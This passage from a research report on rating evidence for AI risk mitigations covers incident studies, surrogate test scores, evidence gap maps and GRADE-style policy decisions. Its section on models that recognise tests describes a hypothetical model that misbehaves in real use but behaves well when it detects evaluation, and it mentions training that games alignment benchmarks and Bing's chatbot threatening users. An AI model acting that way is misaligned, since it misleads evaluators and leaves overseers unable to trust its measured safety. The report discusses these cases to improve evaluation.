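Climate policy provides an example of the third type. *Unmitigated?* cites research by Downar and colleagues, which found that UK listed companies cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the UK required them to report those emissions. The comparison matters because emissions might have been falling everywhere. A researcher could study an AI disclosure law in the same way, by comparing companies that it covers with similar companies that it doesn't. Incident counts would be a poor outcome measure, since the law could raise the number of reported incidents while reducing the number that happen.

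### What organisations did after incidents

*When AI Fails, What Works?*, published in March 2026, started from real incidents instead of frameworks. It pooled 9,705 news articles from the OECD monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. It then used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to list the actions each article explicitly described, and found at least one in 6,893 articles.

They then had the model draft categories from batches of these actions, and compared the drafts with the MIT taxonomy by hand. Nine subcategories were new, which brought the total to 32. The new ones include switching off features, court action, compensation and restrictions on selling a product. The model then labelled each article's actions with up to five subcategories, using about 3.5 per article on average.

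The researchers report a 67% expansion of the MIT taxonomy's coverage, calculated by dividing the 9,629 labels in new subcategories by the 14,365 in the old ones. This is good evidence that framework authors had overlooked much of what organisations do in a crisis. It doesn't measure how often the actions worked, and despite the study's title, that can't be determined from the data.

In one of the study's examples, the model extracted a list of mitigations from an article headlined "YouTube Kids app is STILL showing disturbing videos". The list included removing more than 50 channels and ending advertising on more than 3.5 million videos. The article's main point was that children could still see disturbing videos after YouTube had taken these steps. The list also included an apology, which could not have removed any videos, and a statement, partly a promise, that thousands of people would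 be working around the clock to flag content.

The study also treats "Avoidance & Denial" as a category of mitigation, covering organisations that reject responsibility or deny that harm occurred. The researchers acknowledge that such responses limit liability and don't directly reduce the harm. A mitigation is usually defined as an action meant to make a risk less likely or less harmful, so these responses don't qualify. They are worth recording, but in a field for the organisation's response, where users won't mistake them for safety measures.

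Even a sincere response may appear to work when it doesn't. Suppose that 100 companies each average two AI incidents a year, varying only by chance. In any one year, about five of them will have five or more. If those five appoint ethics boards in response, they will probably average about two incidents the following year, a fall of at least 60%, even if the boards have no effect. This effect, called regression to the mean, is a particular danger with incident data because companies tend to act when things have gone unusually badly.

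Continued incidents also don't show that a mitigation failed. The study lists several penalties for lawyers who filed documents citing court cases that a chatbot had made up, from a US$1,000 donation in Utah to a US$31,000 fine for a California firm. Similar cases kept appearing, but lawyers were probably using chatbots more each year, and there might have been many more invented cases without the penalties.

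Some actions need no comparison group because they make a particular harm impossible. Air Canada suspended its chatbot after an incident that left the airline owing a US$482 refund. An offline chatbot can't give customers false answers, so the evidence for that narrow effect is very strong. The suspension alone doesn't establish whether customers got more accurate answers elsewhere.

A repository can make its "was used after" links more useful by adding a follow-up date. Six or 12 months after an incident, an editor would check whether the organisation kept the measure in place and whether the same kind of failure happened again. If an organisation took several actions at once, the editor should link the outcome to all of them. Articles have an average of 3.5 labels each, and an article with several labels doesn't show which action made the difference.

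### When the outcome is a test score

Companies can test a mitigation quickly in the laboratory by comparing a model's scores with and without it. But these scores are usually surrogate outcomes, which researchers measure in place of the harm itself.

Medicine has learned to be careful with surrogate outcomes, because a treatment can improve the surrogate and still kill patients. Doctors once gave certain drugs to heart attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Mitchell and colleagues, 1991) reports a randomised trial of two of these drugs. Of the 755 patients who received a drug, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo.

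Two AI cases from 2026 raise the same concern, although neither shows that a mitigation did harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several ways of training older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to behave better. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. A company that reported only the test score would have claimed a success that didn't carry over to other situations.

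Other methods in the same study carried over much better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. The study is therefore evidence against trusting scores on tests that resemble the training, but not against alignment training in general. A repository should record whether the developer trained on material similar to the test, and give more weight to results on tests that are very different from the training material.

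The second case concerns misuse. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

The result depends on what the model is compared with. With the mitigation, it scored 9.5 points lower than without it, but 48 points higher than the previous model. The first figure estimates the mitigation's effect and belongs in the "size of effect" field. The second is better evidence of whether attackers now have a better tool, which is what a government would want to know. If a record included only the first, a reader could think the new model was safer than the old one.

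Neither figure measures attacks. Attackers may try again after a failure, and if attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed 96.4% of the time with the mitigation and 99.1% without it, shrinking the gap from 9.5 points to 2.7. The attempts wouldn't be independent, because a task beyond the model's ability stays beyond it, so the real gap would be between these two figures. Moonshot also released the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so a skilled attacker could retrain the model on the missing material, and others could use a different model.

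The mitigation might still prevent some attacks, especially by people with little skill or patience. To find out, researchers would need data on real attacks, such as how often investigators find traces of this model compared with similar ones. That data would be hard to collect and would arrive long after the release. Until then, the lower score supports only the claim that the model became somewhat worse at a hacking test.

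### Models that recognise tests

Models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. This causes more problems in studies of mitigations than in other studies, because a mitigation can change how often a model recognises a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks and never misbehaves when it knows it is in a test. If it recognises 20% of test tasks, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 8%. The developer then trains it on many test-like examples. The model's behaviour in real tasks stays the same, but it now recognises 80% of the tests, and the measured rate falls to 2%. The developer would report a 75% reduction, although users would be no safer.

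Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. Outsiders would need to know what the training data contained, and companies rarely publish that in detail.

Evaluators can look for signs that a model has recognised a test, such as comments in its output that a scenario seems artificial, and report those runs separately. An increase in these signs after a mitigation is a useful warning, but a model may recognise a test without any sign of it in the output. Testing on realistic tasks, or measuring behaviour in ordinary use before and after a change, gives better evidence. For each link, a repository should record whether anyone checked for test recognition and whether its rate changed. If nobody checked, raters should consider lowering the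 certainty rating for indirectness.

### A summary of findings

Medical reviewers collect results like these in a summary-of-findings table, where each row gives an outcome, the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. The table below does this for the cases so far. Rows that compare two versions of a model differing only in the mitigation start at high certainty, because that comparison is close to a controlled experiment.

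| Mitigation | Outcome | Effect | Certainty | Reasons for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cases like the test (Kutasov and colleagues) | misbehaviour on that test | reduced | moderate | the company tested its own models |
| Same | results in separate audits | no improvement | low | same, and a small improvement could have gone unnoticed |
| Training to advise on ethical dilemmas (Kutasov and colleagues) | misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas | cut to about zero | moderate | the company tested its own models |
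| Removing cyberattack material (Moonshot) | score on a hacking test | 90.5% to 81% | moderate | the company's own figures |
| Same | successful attacks | not measured | very low | same, and a test score stands in for attacks (two levels) |
| Actions after incidents (*When AI Fails, What Works?*) | later incidents of the same kind | not measured | very low | no comparison |

Someone who remembered only that the evidence on Moonshot's mitigation was rated "moderate" could easily apply that rating to attacks, for which the evidence is rated very low. Keeping a row for attacks in the table, even though nobody has measured them, makes this mistake less likely. Reviewers should choose the outcomes before they look at the studies, as medical reviewers do in their protocols. Otherwise, the table will tend to contain whatever developers found easiest to measure.

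Funders also can't use the table to find where research is missing. They would need a map of the whole subject, and the table includes only mitigations that someone has already studied or used.

### Evidence gap maps

An evidence gap map is a grid with interventions as rows and outcomes as columns. Each cell shows how many studies have measured the effect of that intervention on that outcome. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie), which funds and collects evaluations of development programmes, has published many of these maps. Readers can click on a cell to see its studies, and colours show how much confidence 3ie has in each systematic review.

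The Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews on social policy, made two maps of research on homelessness. One covers whether programmes worked, and the other covers what helped or hindered them in practice. A similar pair would suit AI, because interviews with engineers can explain why a safeguard fails even if they can't show how much harm it prevents.

A maintainer could base the rows on *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. It reviews the empirical evidence for five safeguards against the worst kinds of misuse, and the limitations of each. The map below uses these five safeguards plus actions taken after incidents. To keep the map small, it includes only the cases in the summary of findings, so "none" does not mean that no study exists.

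| Safeguard | Test that resembles the training or target | Different test | Behaviour in real use | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | 1 comparison, moderate | none | none | none |
| Further training to change behaviour | 1 study, moderate | 1 study, low to moderate | none | none |
| Monitoring use | none | none | none | none |
| Controlling access | none | none | none | none |
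| Evaluation before release | none | none | none | none |
| Actions after incidents | none | none | none | news reports without a comparison |

In the gap map, the cell for further training and a different test contains two conflicting results. Training on test-like cases didn't help in the audits, but training to give ethical advice carried over to a different test. Gap maps show how much evidence exists but not whether the safeguards worked, so a cell can be full of studies in which the safeguard failed. Each cell should therefore link to the relevant rows of a summary-of-findings table.

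An empty cell is informative only if someone has searched for studies that would fill it. A maintainer should therefore mark "searched, found nothing" differently from "not searched yet", and give the date of the search. Some cells should stay empty because the combination makes no sense. Watermarks on AI-generated images, for instance, have no plausible effect on a model's ability to write malware, so studies of that combination aren't worth funding.

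The map would quickly become unmanageable if it covered every mitigation and risk. Crossing the 23 subcategories of the original mitigation taxonomy with the 24 risk subdomains gives 552 cells, even before separating effects on test scores from effects on actual harm. The repository's 2,206 proposals would average four per cell, so a map of proposals could look nearly complete even if almost none of the cells had evidence behind them. A team could start with the ten or so mitigations that governments are considering making mandatory, because a mistake about those would do the most damage.

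### Null results, side effects and combinations

Maintainers need to record null results as carefully as successes, or publication bias will make mitigations look more effective on the map than they are. Kutasov and colleagues helpfully reported the audits in which training on test-like cases brought no improvement.

A report of "no effect" can mean that a mitigation does little or that the test was too small to tell. Suppose that attacks on a model succeed 10 times out of 50 without a filter and 8 times out of 50 with one. The 95% confidence interval for the change in success rate runs from a reduction of 19 percentage points to an increase of 11, so the filter might be very useful or counterproductive. If a larger test finds 1,000 successes out of 5,000 without the filter and 990 out of 5,000 with it, the interval runs only from a reduction of 1.8 points to an increase of 1.4. This is good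 evidence that the filter does little against those attacks. The label for the smaller test should be "inconclusive", because it provides almost no evidence either way.

Side effects should have their own outcome rows. A model that knows less about cyberattacks may also be less useful to people who defend networks. Identity checks on customers may deter criminals, but the company then has to store personal data that someone could steal. If a record includes only the intended benefit, a policymaker can't weigh it against the side effects. A maintainer can list the likely side effects in advance and mark each one as measured or not measured.

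Organisations also combine mitigations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that current techniques have flaws and argues that layering them can offer much stronger protection. That is plausible, but the benefit depends on whether the layers fail on different attacks.

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 attacks on an unprotected model succeed, and a filter and a monitoring system would each cut this to 40 on their own. If the two safeguards miss attacks independently, about 8 will get past both, but if they miss the same 40, adding the second safeguard stops no more attacks. A company that tests each safeguard separately can't tell which result it will get, or whether it will get something in between. To find out, it has to test the model with neither safeguard, with each one alone, and with both.

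A repository should store a combination of mitigations as a separate entry, with its own effect and links to the parts. If researchers tested only the full combination, the repository should not attribute the result to the individual parts. Saeri and colleagues suggest studying how the actions of different organisations reinforce, substitute for or undermine one another. For example, a developer might rely on its customers to monitor for misuse while the customers assume that the developer is doing it. Nobody would then be monitoring, even though each party's records would show a sensible division of labour.

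## Deciding on policy when the evidence is weak

Governments have to decide whether to regulate AI even though the evidence on many risks, and on most mitigations, would be rated low or very low. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

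The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. The evidence of harm from AI-generated media is now robust, for example, whereas the evidence on risks from future systems comes from modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. Companies face the dilemma too. In 2025, several could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

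Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if it will arrive in time. If the only conclusive evidence of a catastrophe is the catastrophe itself, a government that insists on conclusive evidence will act too late to prevent it. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, doubts that better evidence will arrive in time, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. That number is one person's judgement, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on it.

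### The argument for a high standard of evidence

The people who want AI policy tied to credible evidence include politicians, investors and academics. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules work better when they rest on rigorous evidence and broad agreement among experts.
2. AI policy lacks established ways to certify evidence, combine it and reach such agreement.
3. A mistaken rule is costly, especially if it is hard to undo.
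4. Governments should therefore adopt highly committal rules only for risks that meet a high standard of evidence.

Almost everyone agrees that rigorous evidence helps. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) observes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet researchers still know little about what people use AI models for. Bommasani considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available, but finds no established process for forming a consensus. This institutional gap may be smaller now, because the United Nations has since set up a scientific panel on AI.

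A low GRADE score doesn't disqualify evidence from use in health policy. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) explains that the evidence on public health measures is often of low or very low certainty and that policymakers must decide anyway. Bommasani cites this paper but writes that health officials use GRADE scores to determine which evidence is eligible for use in policy, which makes the comparison with medicine misleading in this respect.

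The claim about harmful mistakes also applies to inaction. If a government lets a company publish a dangerous model's weights, nobody can recall them afterwards, so permission can be as hard to undo as a ban.

The conclusion is also narrower than some of its supporters suggest, because it covers only highly committal rules. It is not an objection to a duty to report incidents. Several members of Congress went further when they opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, arguing that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. Until such casualties occur, that objection applies whether or not the danger is real.

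### The argument that the standard can be too high

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply with an argument of their own:

1. The available evidence covers some risks much better than others.
2. A government that insists on strong evidence will therefore neglect certain risks systematically.
3. Industries facing regulation have used calls for more evidence to delay it.
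4. Some rules produce evidence, and a government can pass them before it knows which risks are serious.
5. Weak evidence is therefore a reason to pass those rules now.

The evidence is uneven. Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, and researchers have found that many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capabilities. Safety records can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded. But when evidence is missing, the risk could as easily be small as large. There is good reason to expect the missing evidence to be worse only where companies choose what to disclose.

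Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". By then, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The tobacco case therefore shows that people can deny strong evidence, which is a different problem from setting the standard too high. Climate change is a better comparison, since a physicist was arguing in 1990 that the science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In both cases the warnings proved correct, so estimating how often early action proves worthwhile would require counting false alarms too.

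Casper and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, which called for evidence-based policy, as evidence of industry influence on the AI debate. Five of the 17 had business affiliations that the article didn't list. The omission is a good reason for fuller disclosure, but it doesn't refute the article's argument.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined one way industry might exert influence, which is by overwhelming regulators with technical material in public comments. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence overall than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more legal sources. This is evidence against that form of influence,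 but it doesn't settle how much influence companies have, because a regulator may give more weight to a large company's comment than to a well-referenced one. Companies can also fund research or lobby in private, which the study did not cover.

The reply is strongest where it distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. A mistaken label requirement usually creates some needless paperwork, while a mistaken ban can remove a useful product.

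Casper and colleagues call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the "laundry list of societal-scale risks from AI", and cite the MIT AI Risk Repository for the list. But the repository doesn't show how large those risks are. The case for process rules is better without this comparison, since it requires only that the rules cost little and have a reasonable chance of producing useful information.

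The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. The 2024 article also calls for a registry, model evaluations and incident reporting, though it doesn't specify what regulators should do. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. They mainly disagree over whether weak evidence can ever justify a restriction.

### How GRADE users get from evidence to a recommendation

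GRADE users rate the certainty of the evidence and the strength of a recommendation separately. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel makes a strong recommendation when the benefits of an action clearly outweigh its drawbacks, and a conditional one when the balance is less clear. If certainty is low, the recommendation is conditional except in special circumstances.

Certainty is only one of the criteria the panel considers. The table applies the criteria of Moberg and colleagues to an invented rule that companies must delay publishing a model's weights until outside testers finish their work.

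| Criterion | Question about the rule |
|---|---|
| Priority of the problem | How severe and urgent is misuse of open models, and how many people could it affect? |
| Benefits | How much misuse would the delay prevent? |
| Harms | How much useful research would it hold up? |
| Certainty | How far can the panel trust those two estimates? |
| Values | How do the people affected weigh a small chance of disaster against slower research? |
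| Balance | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? |
| Resources | What would the tests cost, and is the benefit worth it? |
| Equity | Would researchers who can't afford paid models lose most? |
| Acceptability | Would developers and the public accept the rule? |
| Feasibility | Are there enough qualified testers? |

Certainty here means certainty about the rule's effects. The dispute over evidence-based AI policy is mostly about whether the risks are real, and that question needs a separate rating.

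Similar lists exist outside clinical medicine. *Evidence-to-decision frameworks* (Norris, Aung and colleagues, 2021) compared 18 frameworks, including four for environmental health. All 18 covered the harms of an intervention, 15 covered certainty and 12 covered equity, but only two covered human rights. An AI panel would probably want to add human rights, since the OECD counts human rights violations as AI incidents.

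Moberg and colleagues illustrate the method with a recommendation on community groups for pregnant women. The panel judged the benefits moderate, the harms trivial and the certainty of the evidence low. Because the harms were trivial, acting on weak evidence carried little risk. The panel recommended the groups conditionally, for rural areas with little access to health services, where the studies probably took place.

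A government can't make a "conditional" decision, but it can do more than adopt or reject a measure. Moberg and colleagues list six options: adopt it fully, adopt it and evaluate the effects, pilot it first, adopt it only in some places or for some people, postpone the decision, or reject the measure. Evaluations and pilots help with the evidence dilemma because the government learns while it acts.

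### Strong recommendations on low certainty

GRADE's developers identified five situations in which a strong recommendation can be reasonable despite low or very low certainty. The medical examples come from MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, and the AI examples are invented.

| Situation | Medical example | AI example |
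|---|---|---|
| Life is in danger and the action might help | give the antiviral oseltamivir for avian influenza | disconnect an AI agent that is disrupting a hospital's network |
| The benefit is uncertain and the harm is well established | don't give azathioprine with prednisone for a type of lung scarring | don't scan everyone's private messages for AI scams |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | treat an early stomach lymphoma with antibiotics before surgery or radiation | choose the content filter that doesn't store users' data |
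| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be more harmful | avoid certain newer blood thinners in pregnancy | avoid the model that may leak patients' records |
| The action could do catastrophic harm | don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | don't let an AI system launch nuclear weapons |

In each case, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Patients would have taken an unnecessary drug if oseltamivir turned out not to work against avian influenza, but some of them would have died if it worked and doctors had withheld it.

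For AI, a panel's recommendation can depend heavily on whether it treats the action as releasing a model or as adopting a rule that restricts release. In the first case, possible catastrophic harm supports a strong recommendation against release. In the second, the panel has to show that the rule might prevent deaths and that its downsides are tolerable. Someone who wants a particular answer could choose the framing that makes it easier to reach, so a panel should work through both.

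Panels often make strong recommendations outside these five situations. *Discordant and inappropriate discordant recommendations in consensus and evidence based guidelines* (Yao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) examined US guidelines on heart disease and cancer and found 354 strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence, of which only 66 fitted one of the five situations. Recommendations that the panels labelled as consensus-based had about 2.5 times the odds of being unjustifiably strong. This result is a reason for caution about relying on expert consensus to make up for missing evidence on AI.

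*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (2023) found that, in eight national guidelines, most of the strong recommendations based on weak evidence did match one of the situations. This is only partly reassuring, because none of the guidelines mentioned it. The researchers found the matches afterwards, which is easier than justifying a recommendation in advance. An AI panel that makes an exception should name the situation and explain why it applies.

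### Two risks with the same rating

Suppose a panel rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for two risks. One is that heavy use of AI tools weakens people's critical thinking, for which Bengio and colleagues report some early evidence. The other is that a model with published weights helps a novice make a biological weapon.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes setting the evidence required according to the severity and distribution of errors, whether they are reversible, and what alternatives exist. By that standard, the two risks call for different policies:

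| Policy | Weaker critical thinking | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Research | yes, such as trials that compare classes with and without AI tools | yes, but without waiting for the results before acting |
| Reporting duties | light ones, such as how much students use the tools | yes, including full test results for the government before release |
| Temporary limits | as a pilot in some schools | a delay in publishing the weights of models that fail or have not completed the tests |
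| Prohibition | no | possibly, for publishing the weights of models shown to give substantial help |

A simple calculation shows why the same rating can lead to different policies. A limit is worth its cost if

*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the harm without the limit, *s* is the share of the harm that the limit would prevent, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the limit. Suppose that each limit costs $200 million and would prevent half of the harm. If a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage, the limit is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.4%. If weaker critical thinking would cost $2 billion, *p* has to be above 20%.

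The gap widens if one harm can be reversed and the other can't. If a government could undo three quarters of the damage to critical thinking by acting a year later, acting now would prevent only the remaining $500 million of damage, and *p* would have to be above 80% to justify it. Deaths from an attack can't be undone, so the threshold for that risk stays at 0.4%.

If experts put the probability of an attack anywhere from 0.01% to 2%, the calculation could show the limit to be a bargain or a waste of money. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether an action remains justified under each credible possibility. Cheap tests and reports are more likely to meet that standard than an expensive delay.

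Severity alone shouldn't decide the policy either, because someone can justify almost any ban by imagining a large enough disaster. The panel should require a plausible account of how the harm would happen and weigh the limit's drawbacks, including the loss of research that open models make possible. Any temporary limit should have an expiry date and a list of the test results that would end it sooner. Otherwise, it could become the kind of entrenched measure that Bengio and colleagues warn about.

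Some measures depend less on estimating each risk. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to adapt. A hospital with offline backups, for example, is better prepared for a cyberattack whether or not AI made the attack easier. This approach can complement limits on AI but can't always replace them, because some harms are too large to recover from.

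### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues propose 15 goals for process rules. Sorting them by the information they would provide shows how they could help an AI risk repository:

| Information | Goals |
|---|---|
| Independent testing | government AI institutes; risk assessments by third parties |
| Which systems exist | registration of models; descriptions of their intended uses and scale; reports on computing power |
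| How companies manage risk | internal risk assessments; plans to reduce risk; security measures; shutdown procedures |
| What happens in use | monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether companies' accounts are reliable | access to documents; comparison of companies' documents in court; protection for whistleblowers |

Incident reports would cover events that journalists miss, and monitoring could show how many people use a system. With both, a repository's maintainers could begin to calculate rates of harm.

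In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against the list of goals. The European Union had fully adopted nine and the UK only one, by setting up a government AI institute. None of the seven fully required independent risk assessments. Some of these laws have since changed, so the comparison needs repeating.

Mandatory documents can still be uninformative. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that companies should not put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. They propose requiring the documents and letting courts compare them with those of similar companies. That might raise standards, but companies could also learn to write equally vague documents. A regulator should therefore specify what the documents must contain, such as the number of tests, the failures and the model version.

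Cotra argues that companies should publish much more of their evidence about loss of control before anyone focuses on verifying their claims. Many of the claims are too imprecise to verify. Published evidence would let competitors copy safety methods that work, and would bring in scientists who don't profit from faster development. It would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, because nobody can tell from a verdict alone whether an evaluator investigated carefully or went easy on the company.

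Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, acknowledges that full openness isn't possible. METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. For biological risks, publishing everything could also help attackers. Casper and colleagues' proposal is better suited to those risks because it would give the government the complete documents and the public a redacted version.

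### How to word a rating

The entry "Loss of control: very low" in a table means that the evidence is poor, but a busy official may take it to mean that there is almost nothing to worry about. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* gives the standard GRADE definition of very low certainty, which is that the true effect is "likely to be substantially different" from the estimate.

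Readers are especially likely to confuse very low certainty with very low risk when the subject is AI, because companies describe the risk itself as "very low", as Anthropic did for sabotage by its models. If a panel rated the certainty of that claim as very low, a reader could easily think the panel agreed with it.

A maintainer can prevent most of these mistakes by never displaying a level on its own:

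| Misleading label | Clearer wording |
|---|---|
| Loss of control: very low | Nobody can estimate reliably how likely this is. It has never happened on a catastrophic scale, so no direct evidence is possible yet. The harm could be extreme. |
| Self-harm linked to chatbots: very low | Individual cases exist, but it is very uncertain whether chatbots increase or reduce the total. |
| Removing cyberattack data: very low | The model scored lower on a hacking test. Nobody has measured whether the change prevents attacks. |
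| No evidence | We searched on 1 December 2026 and found no studies. |

Grey is a better colour than green for marking very low certainty in the database, because readers will probably take green to mean "safe". Sorting records by severity is also a better default than sorting by certainty, which puts the least understood risks at the bottom, where an official who reads only the first page won't see them.

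Readers could also make the opposite mistake, because "very uncertain" next to "extreme harm" could make a remote possibility sound likely. A maintainer can test for both misreadings by showing 20 officials the wording and asking how likely they think the harm is. If many answer "unlikely" or "likely" when the right answer is "nobody knows", the wording needs revising.

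## Checking whether a repository is fit for policy use

Clear wording doesn't make a rating reliable if the records behind it are out of date or full of duplicates. A policy analyst who wants to cite a repository rarely has time to repeat its search or recode its entries, but can learn a lot from its methods paper, its website and a small sample of records.

### A checklist for one afternoon

| Item | What to look for | What counts as failure |
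|---|---|---|
| Protocol | a dated plan with the question, the inclusion rules and any later changes | no written rules, or undisclosed changes |
| Last full search | the date and the sources searched | no date, or a "living" repository that last searched over 12 months ago |
| Change log | records added, altered, merged and removed in each version | totals that change without explanation |
| Stable identifiers | a permanent code for each record and category | codes that move or get reused |
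| Duplicate rate | a published figure, or a test on a random sample | no figure, and several duplicates in the sample |
| Coder agreement | kappa or a similar figure for the label you plan to use | no figure, or a figure for a different label |
| Certainty ratings | a level and reasons for each claim | citations presented as proof |
| Links to outcomes | a comparison and a measured effect for each mitigation | one label for both proposed and tested measures |
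| Open data | a full download with a licence | a search page only |
| Funding and conflicts | the funders, their role, and the staff's other jobs | no statement |
| Plan for closure | a trigger, a public notice and an archived copy | no plan, or one that relies on staff who may have left |

Ten of these items take about ten minutes each. Estimating the duplicate rate takes an hour or more, because repositories seldom publish one. The analyst can draw 30 records at random and search the database for others that describe the same thing. If 6 of the 30 have a match, an estimated 20% of records have duplicates, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 39%. That result is enough to show that the repository's counts are unsafe to quote, but the interval is too wide to correct them. If none of the 30 has a match, the true share is probably below 10%.

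Conflict-of-interest statements should cover jobs as well as money. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, is a good example. Its notes disclose that one author has since moved to Anthropic, one adviser to OpenAI, and another author to the state office that receives companies' incident reports.

Adding up the passes to get a score would be a mistake, because a repository that passes ten items but fails the one on links to outcomes would still be useless for showing that a rule works.

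### What AMSTAR 2, ROBIS and FAIR cover

Analysts can borrow from three existing instruments, though none was designed for AI risk repositories. AMSTAR 2, which Shea, Reeves and colleagues published in 2017, has 16 questions for appraising reviews of health treatments. Seven are critical, including whether the reviewers registered a protocol, searched thoroughly and justified their exclusions. Readers should have low confidence in a review with one critical flaw, and critically low confidence in a review with two or more.

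AMSTAR 2 is useful for judging the search. For full marks, reviewers must have searched within 24 months of completing the review. Slattery and colleagues published their paper about 23 months after searching the databases, so they only just met this standard. An analyst who uses the repository in December 2026 will be relying on a search much older than 24 months.

The tool also covers whether two people selected the studies and extracted the data, at least for a sample. Two members of the MIT team read 10% of the full-text documents, only about nine, and agreed on all of them. For extraction, the team practised on random samples, then worked individually, and reported no agreement figure.

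Other parts of AMSTAR 2 don't fit. Two of its critical questions are whether reviewers assessed the risk of bias in each study and whether they took it into account. Frameworks have no results to appraise, so an analyst who answered "no" to both would have to rate the MIT repository "critically low". That rating would unfairly make a well-documented search look no better than a careless list.

ROBIS, which Whiting, Savović and colleagues published in 2016, relies more on judgement. Users look for problems in four areas (the inclusion rules, the search and selection, data collection and appraisal, and the synthesis) and then rate the overall risk of bias as low, high or unclear. They check, for example, whether the reviewers followed the rules they had set in advance. The MIT team's two late exclusions would raise a concern here, though a smaller one because the team disclosed them. Unlike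 AMSTAR 2, ROBIS does not cover the reviewers' funding or conflicts of interest.

Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues set out the 15 FAIR principles for data in 2016, under the headings findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Under these principles, data should have permanent identifiers, a clear licence and a record of where they came from. Descriptions of a dataset should also remain available after the data are gone, which helps if a repository closes.

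The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), an archive of AI laws and other governance documents, follows several of these principles. Its June 2026 release has a version number (1.30.0), a public download and a checksum, which lets users confirm that their copy is complete and unaltered.

FAIR data can still be wrong, because a database of invented incidents could meet all 15 principles. It can also be private, since the principles allow restricted access as long as the conditions are clear. So an analyst has to check accuracy and openness separately from FAIR compliance. None of the three instruments is much help with duplicate incidents or the effects of mitigations.

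### Four repositories compared

The table applies the checklist to four repositories. "Check" marks an item that the analyst should confirm with the maintainer. The mitigations column covers the 2025 version, which has 831 records and uses the methods that Saeri and colleagues describe. The larger 2026 version needs a separate assessment.

| Item | MIT risks | MIT mitigations (2025) | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
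|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | yes, with later changes disclosed | no, an informal scan | partly, a public editors' guide | partly, a published method |
| Last full search | no, April 2024 | no | no, relies on submissions | yes, daily news |
| Change log | partly, dated versions but no list of changed records | check | partly, snapshots that users can compare | check |
| Stable identifiers | partly, two subdomain numbers differ between paper and website | yes, one for each mitigation | yes, for incidents and reports | check |
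| Duplicate rate | no | no | partly, editors group reports but give no rate | no, and long stories can become several entries |
| Coder agreement | no figure for risk labels | no figure | check for each taxonomy | check |
| Certainty ratings | no | no | partly, for some incidents | no |
| Links to outcomes | no, outside its purpose | no, some records name a risk but none an effect | no | no |
| Open data | yes | yes | yes | partly, filtered downloads |
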